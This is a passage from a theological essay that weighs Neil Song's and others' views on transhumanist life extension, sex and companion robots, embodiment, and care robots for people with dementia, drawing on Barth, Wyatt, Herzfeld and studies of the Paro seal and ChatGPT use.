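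The diagnosis fits More and Kurzweil better than it fits most geneticists. Researchers looking for the gene behind cystic fibrosis want to treat the disease, and may not be thinking about salvation at all. Buitendag himself adds that the genome project "is not in itself reductionist", because reductionism is a way of understanding the results. The same distinction applies to AI research, so a careless version of Song's complaint would misjudge the people who do it.

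Arguments against materialism do not fit transhumanists well. Those who hope to upload a mind to a computer treat the person as a pattern that could leave the body. That view is closer to Descartes's than to the strict materialist view that a person is a living body. Some transhumanists are also religious. *The Transhuman, the Posthuman, & the Truly Human*, a theological blog series on Patheos, lists evangelical, Mormon and Buddhist versions of the movement. A Christian transhumanist could agree with everything Song says about naturalist materialism and still want to live for a thousand years.

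### Finite life as a gift

Song answers that wish with a different argument, which he draws from the Swiss theologian Karl Barth. The title of Song (2016), *Technological Immortalization and Original Mortality*, plays on "original sin", suggesting that human beings were mortal from the beginning, as part of God's good creation. Its subtitle refers to Barth's "celebration of finitude". The theologian Michael Mawson (2018) explains in *Theological Anthropology and Extending Life* that, for Barth, each person has an "allotted time", and this limit directs people towards God and one another. In Barth's account, people since the fall have experienced the limit only as something that stands against them, but they can recover its proper meaning by looking to Christ, who took on a limited human lifespan himself. Mawson names Song among the ethicists who conclude from this that Christians should resist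 radical life extension, or at least not actively pursue it.

The difficulty is that Paul calls death "the last enemy" and the wages of sin. Radner explains in *Mortality* that the Bible can be read as saying either that God made humans mortal or that they became mortal through the fall. Older Christian tradition kept both readings. Song's title emphasizes the first, and a Christian who emphasizes the second has less reason to celebrate mortality. Mawson's example of the second emphasis is Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the German theologian whom the Nazis executed. Bonhoeffer held that fallen people experience life itself as a burden, and that the more passionately they seek more of it, the more death ensnares them. Mawson thinks this explains the craving for longer life but gives Christians less help in resisting the technology.

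The Christian hope for eternal life is different from the transhumanist hope for more years. Barth held that God takes a finite life, with its beginning and its end, into his own eternity, rather than adding more time to the end of it. This was his answer to the objection that Christians, who hope for eternal life, are badly placed to tell others to accept death. Still, someone dying at forty might reasonably want both eternal life and more years.

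Barth's argument is much stronger against people who want to abolish death than against those who would like to live to 150, because a life of 150 years is still finite. Even if it is good that God gives people a limited time, that does not establish how long the time should be. Life expectancy in Britain has roughly doubled since the early Victorian period, and hardly any Christians think the higher child mortality of their great-grandparents' time was closer to what God intended.

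*Why Christians Should Not Embrace Extreme Transhumanism* (2025), an article in *Christian Bioethics*, avoids this problem because its argument does not depend on the length of a life. It holds that a living animal constitutes each human person, and that replacing the animal's organic parts with inorganic ones would kill it. Someone who rebuilt a person this way could not call the death a side effect, because the rebuilding works by taking the animal apart. The argument does not count against a pacemaker or an artificial hip, since the patient remains a living animal.

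## Bodies, desire and robots as companions

Song's 2020 chapter *Desiring machines* discusses sex robots, one kind of companion robot. Companion robots offer company, affection or sex, and their makers want people to treat them more like human beings, whereas transhumanists hope to make people more like machines.

### Sex robots

The chapter's subtitle refers to a paradox, but Durham's record of Song's chapter has no abstract, and the publisher describes only the volume as a whole. These sources don't establish what the paradox is, or what Song thinks people desire in one another that a machine cannot supply. The publisher lists questions for the whole book, including whether love always has to be reciprocal and whose desires technologies serve. In his introduction, Midson defines love broadly, as a feature of relations between oneself and others, "real, idealized or imagined". By that definition,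 a man could love a sex robot, though that love might not benefit him.

In *Covenant and Calling* (2014), his book on same-sex relationships, Song argues that the Church should recognise committed partnerships that are faithful, permanent and fruitful, even if they are not open to having children. If these qualities are what matter in a sexual relationship, a robot lacks the first, faithfulness, because it has made no promise and cannot choose to leave. This is an inference from a book about human couples, and Song may have argued differently in 2020.

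David Levy, a British chess master who writes about AI, made the best-known case for sex robots in *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007). He predicted that within about fifty years people would have intense and fulfilling relationships with robots, and that the robots would be able to fall in love too. He listed the reasons psychologists give for falling in love, such as discovering that someone resembles you and likes you, and argued that engineers could reproduce most of them. He also expected robots to improve people's sex lives, especially for people without a partner.

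Levy's argument about falling in love has a weakness. People find being liked attractive because they assume the liking is real. An engineer who produced the signs of liking without the liking would be acting like a confidence trickster. Levy can reply that the robots really will love their owners, but then his case depends on the robots becoming conscious.

Wyatt (2020), in *Artificial intelligence and simulated relationships*, describes a more modest argument that makes no claim about love. Some writers say that sex with a machine, even if it is worse than sex with a loving partner, is better than none for people such as prisoners or those with learning disabilities. This argument is harder to answer, because telling someone with little prospect of a partner that a partner would be better doesn't help them. Wyatt himself thinks the law will have to restrict sex robots to protect children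 and adults from the effects of acting out abuse on a humanlike machine.

Kwan (2024), in *Sex Robot Utopianism and the Transhumanist Vision*, argues that Levy's hopes largely mirror those of the transhumanists, and that criticisms of each reinforce criticisms of the other. The comparison suits Levy's prediction that robots will transform human ideas of love, but it suits the case of the prisoner much less. Some criticisms also do not apply to both. For example, theologians often complain that transhumanists despise the body, but this complaint fits Levy poorly because his hopes include better sex.

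According to the NetGalley reviewer, Andrew Graystone argues in his chapter of the 2021 volume that sexualised robots, like all sexual material, limit the user to an orgasm without any connection or context. Jennifer George, a computer scientist who reviewed the volume, raises the case of devices that do not look human and that couples might use together. Graystone's objection seems weak there, because the couple still have each other. Graystone also suggests that the distinction people now draw between the virtual and the real may be cultural and could disappear within decades. People might then stop missing the connection, but that would not mean the robot had provided it.

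Other critics object to the deception. An article from the Ethos Institute, a Christian organisation in Singapore, cites the robot ethicist John Sullins, who thinks it wrong to use an illusion of humanness to make people credit a machine with more feelings than they should. The article adds that the illusion can disrespect human dignity. The objection is more convincing when the user is confused than when an adult has knowingly bought a robot.

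### What a relationship needs

The audience at a 2019 conference in Durham watched a video in which a child tells a robot "I love you" and the robot says it back. Straine (2020) comments in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* that "only one of them means it". Most people would agree, but it is harder to say what the robot would need in order to mean it.

In *The Artifice of Intelligence*, Herzfeld (2023) starts from four conditions that Karl Barth set for a true relationship: looking the other person in the eye, speaking and listening, helping, and doing it gladly. She connects these with embodiment, communication, agency and emotion, and argues from the incarnation that a full relationship needs a body. A humanoid robot can already partly meet the first three conditions, since it can turn its face to someone, hold a conversation and fetch a glass of water. Nobody has good reason to think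 it is glad. But a tired nurse who helps a patient to the toilet at five in the morning may not be glad either, and she is still in a relationship with him. Unlike her, the robot apparently cannot mind what it is asked to do.

A reviewer of Herzfeld's *The Artifice of Intelligence* in *Reading Religion* notes that disability theologians have criticised Barth's first condition because it makes relationship depend on sight. Herzfeld can answer that eye contact stands for bodily presence, and that blind people can be as fully present as anyone, but she then has to explain what bodily presence adds.

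In *Responsive Bodies*, the theologians Balle and Nissen offer an explanation they call the "responsive body hypothesis". A living body must keep itself alive, so food, warmth and danger matter to it. It feels hunger or pain when something is wrong, and Balle and Nissen, following the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, trace consciousness to such feelings. People also understand one another through their bodies. Someone facing an angry man, for example, tenses up before thinking about it. Balle and Nissen connect this with the image of God. If being in God's image means being able to answer God, above all by loving one's neighbour, then people give that answer with their bodies.

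Balle and Nissen's account is weakest on understanding. They doubt that a machine without bodily needs could grasp a situation, for instance by telling whether a teenager is angry or ashamed. Language models, which have no bodies, now do this well from a written description, so a machine can evidently do it without needing food or warmth. Balle and Nissen are more convincing about what matters to a machine, since a robot doesn't go hungry when its battery runs down and isn't hurt when a friend lets it down.

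They also mention studies in which people empathise with lifelike robots that seem to be in pain. So the bodily responses that attach people to their neighbours also attach them to machines, whether or not the machines feel anything. Wyatt observes that manufacturers take advantage of this by giving robots large, friendly eyes and a voice.

In *Personhood and Creation in an Age of Robots and AI*, Burdett is more welcoming to such attachments. He borrows Martin Buber's distinction between I-It relations, in which a person studies or uses something, and I-You relations, in which a person addresses another with full attention. Buber thought a person could have an I-You relation with a tree or even a Greek column. Burdett concludes that people should say "you" to artefacts more often, because a society that sees only resources uses them up, and because a well-made thing can connect its users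 with its maker. He sets the limit where artefacts keep people from genuine relationships with one another, though he worries that this limit may itself be a way of treating others as objects.

Song's point about makers implies that someone who confides in a companion robot is partly in touch with the company behind it. Wyatt similarly observes that a chatbot's sensitive replies are the ones its programmers have chosen to prioritise. Unlike a potter who has sold a mug, the company keeps some power over the buyer, because it can alter the companion after the sale or withdraw it, as the makers of the therapy chatbot Woebot did with their app in 2025.

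### Human beings without bodies

According to the NetGalley reviewer, Stephen Williams comments in the 2021 volume that people can be human without bodies, as they are between death and resurrection. If that is right, it is a difficulty for anyone who relies on embodiment, because a chatbot's lack of a body does not show that it cannot take part in a relationship. Prayer supports the same conclusion, since Christians speak to God the Father, who has no body.

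Christians have several ways to respond. Turner, in an Edinburgh doctoral thesis, denies that there is any disembodied state. He argues that such a state conflicts with three beliefs many Christians hold together: that the resurrection of the body is not superfluous, that people enter paradise immediately after death, and that the person who rises is the one who died. Thomas Aquinas held that the soul survives death but the human person does not exist again until God raises the body. *Disembodied Souls without Dualism* defends his view on the ground that it explains why the resurrection matters so much. If Aquinas is right, Williams's comment is mistaken, because what exists between death and resurrection is not a human being.

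An essay published by Biola University, an evangelical university in California, takes a position closer to Williams's. Its author expects people to exist without bodies after death, but denies that this is their natural or permanent state. This still distinguishes the dead from a chatbot, because the dead have lived as bodies and will do so again. But on this view, embodiment is the normal condition of human beings rather than what defines them.

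Song's argument from calling largely avoids the problem. In Mark's Gospel, Jesus argues that God is still the God of Abraham long after Abraham's death. If God's calling lasts in the same way, the dead keep their human status whether or not they have bodies in the meantime.

### A robot for someone with dementia

Song does not appear to have published anything specifically on care robots, so applying his principles to them requires inference. Suppose a retired teacher with dementia lives in a care home where a robot lifts her out of bed, reminds her to drink and take her tablets, and talks to her when she is upset.

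Song's principles would permit a robot to lift a woman in a care home. Care homes already use hoists, a robot would spare the carers' backs, and she might find it less embarrassing than being lifted by two strangers. The one worry is that being lifted by carers may be most of the human touch she gets in a day.

Reminders about water and tablets also seem harmless. It is different when she asks what time her husband, who died years ago, will be home. The robot can tell her again that he is dead, lie to her, or change the subject. Human carers face the same choice, and Song's argument doesn't show which answer is best. But if she has the same dignity as anyone else, people who know her should make that choice rather than leave it to a default setting her family has never seen.

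On his principles, the comforting would be the most questionable part. Playing songs from her youth is fine, but a machine that tells her "I know how you feel" is saying something false. Wyatt discusses a proposed law, the "Turing Red Flag", that would require designers to prevent people from mistaking a machine for a human being, for instance by having a chatbot remind its users that it is a machine. Such a reminder would help most adults, but she might forget it within a minute. For Song, her calling is the same as when she was teaching, so her claim on other people's company should be as strong as it was then. Someone who bases human worth on mental capacities might instead say that she loses nothing if she cannot tell a machine from a person.

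That would not rule out using the robot at three in the morning if the alternative were letting her cry alone, but it would count against a care home that dismissed its night staff because the robot kept the residents quiet.

Wyatt, who spent his career as a doctor for newborn babies, is stricter. He thinks the essence of care is one person telling another, in words and actions, "I am a human being like you". He considers a machine's compassion inauthentic, however well its makers mean, because a machine cannot know what it is to suffer or fear death. Stoddart similarly argues in *Artificial pastoral care* that pastoral carers should embrace their own finitude. Unlike Song, Wyatt would have to reconsider part of his reasoning if a robot could suffer, because that reasoning depends on shared experience.

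Owen reread Wyatt's chapter on health care after he had a frightening medical emergency. He was thankful that human beings had looked after him, but admitted that at the time he might have accepted help from any source. His experience supports Wyatt's view that human care is best, though it also supports the robot's defenders, who think people will settle for a robot.

Wyatt denies that a shortage of carers makes robots necessary. He thinks more than enough people could do the work, but too few do it because society gives it low status and low pay. Better pay would surely help, but it would not provide a carer at every bedside all night.

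Song also retells the psychologist Sherry Turkle's story of Miriam, an elderly woman living alone in a care facility. Miriam was upset after a difficult exchange with her son and believed that Paro, a robot baby seal, was sad too. She stroked it and told it that she knew life was hard. Turkle comments that Miriam felt close to another but "was in fact alone". Turkle is right, but Miriam was giving comfort as well as receiving it, and people in care homes have few chances to look after anyone. A cat might have been better for her, because it would have benefited from the attention.

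### Measuring the effects

In a trial published in 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues tested Paro, a robotic seal, with 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned each home to one of three groups. Residents in the first group had the robot for fifteen minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. The second group had the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the third had only their usual care. Compared with usual care, the working robot gave residents more pleasure, and they seemed less agitated on video, although a standard questionnaire showed no difference in agitation. The working robot outperformed the switched-off one only in engaging the attention of residents, who talked to it and looked at it more.

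A care home could reasonably conclude that a cheap soft toy would provide much of the benefit. The trial does not test Wyatt's claim about human solidarity, because no group had a human visitor instead of the robot. Even if the robot had matched a visitor on every measure, that would show only that residents were equally content. Sedatives can also calm residents, but few people think that calm residents are owed nothing more.

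A 2025 study by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voice styles, and to have different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot for longer each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use, and the study had no comparison group without a chatbot.

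Such studies can help to show whether a machine is displacing human company, which is when Burdett would object, though they cannot show what worth a person has. A robot seal might encourage grandchildren to visit, or their parents might use it as an excuse to stay away. A care home could find out by counting visits before and after it introduces the seal.
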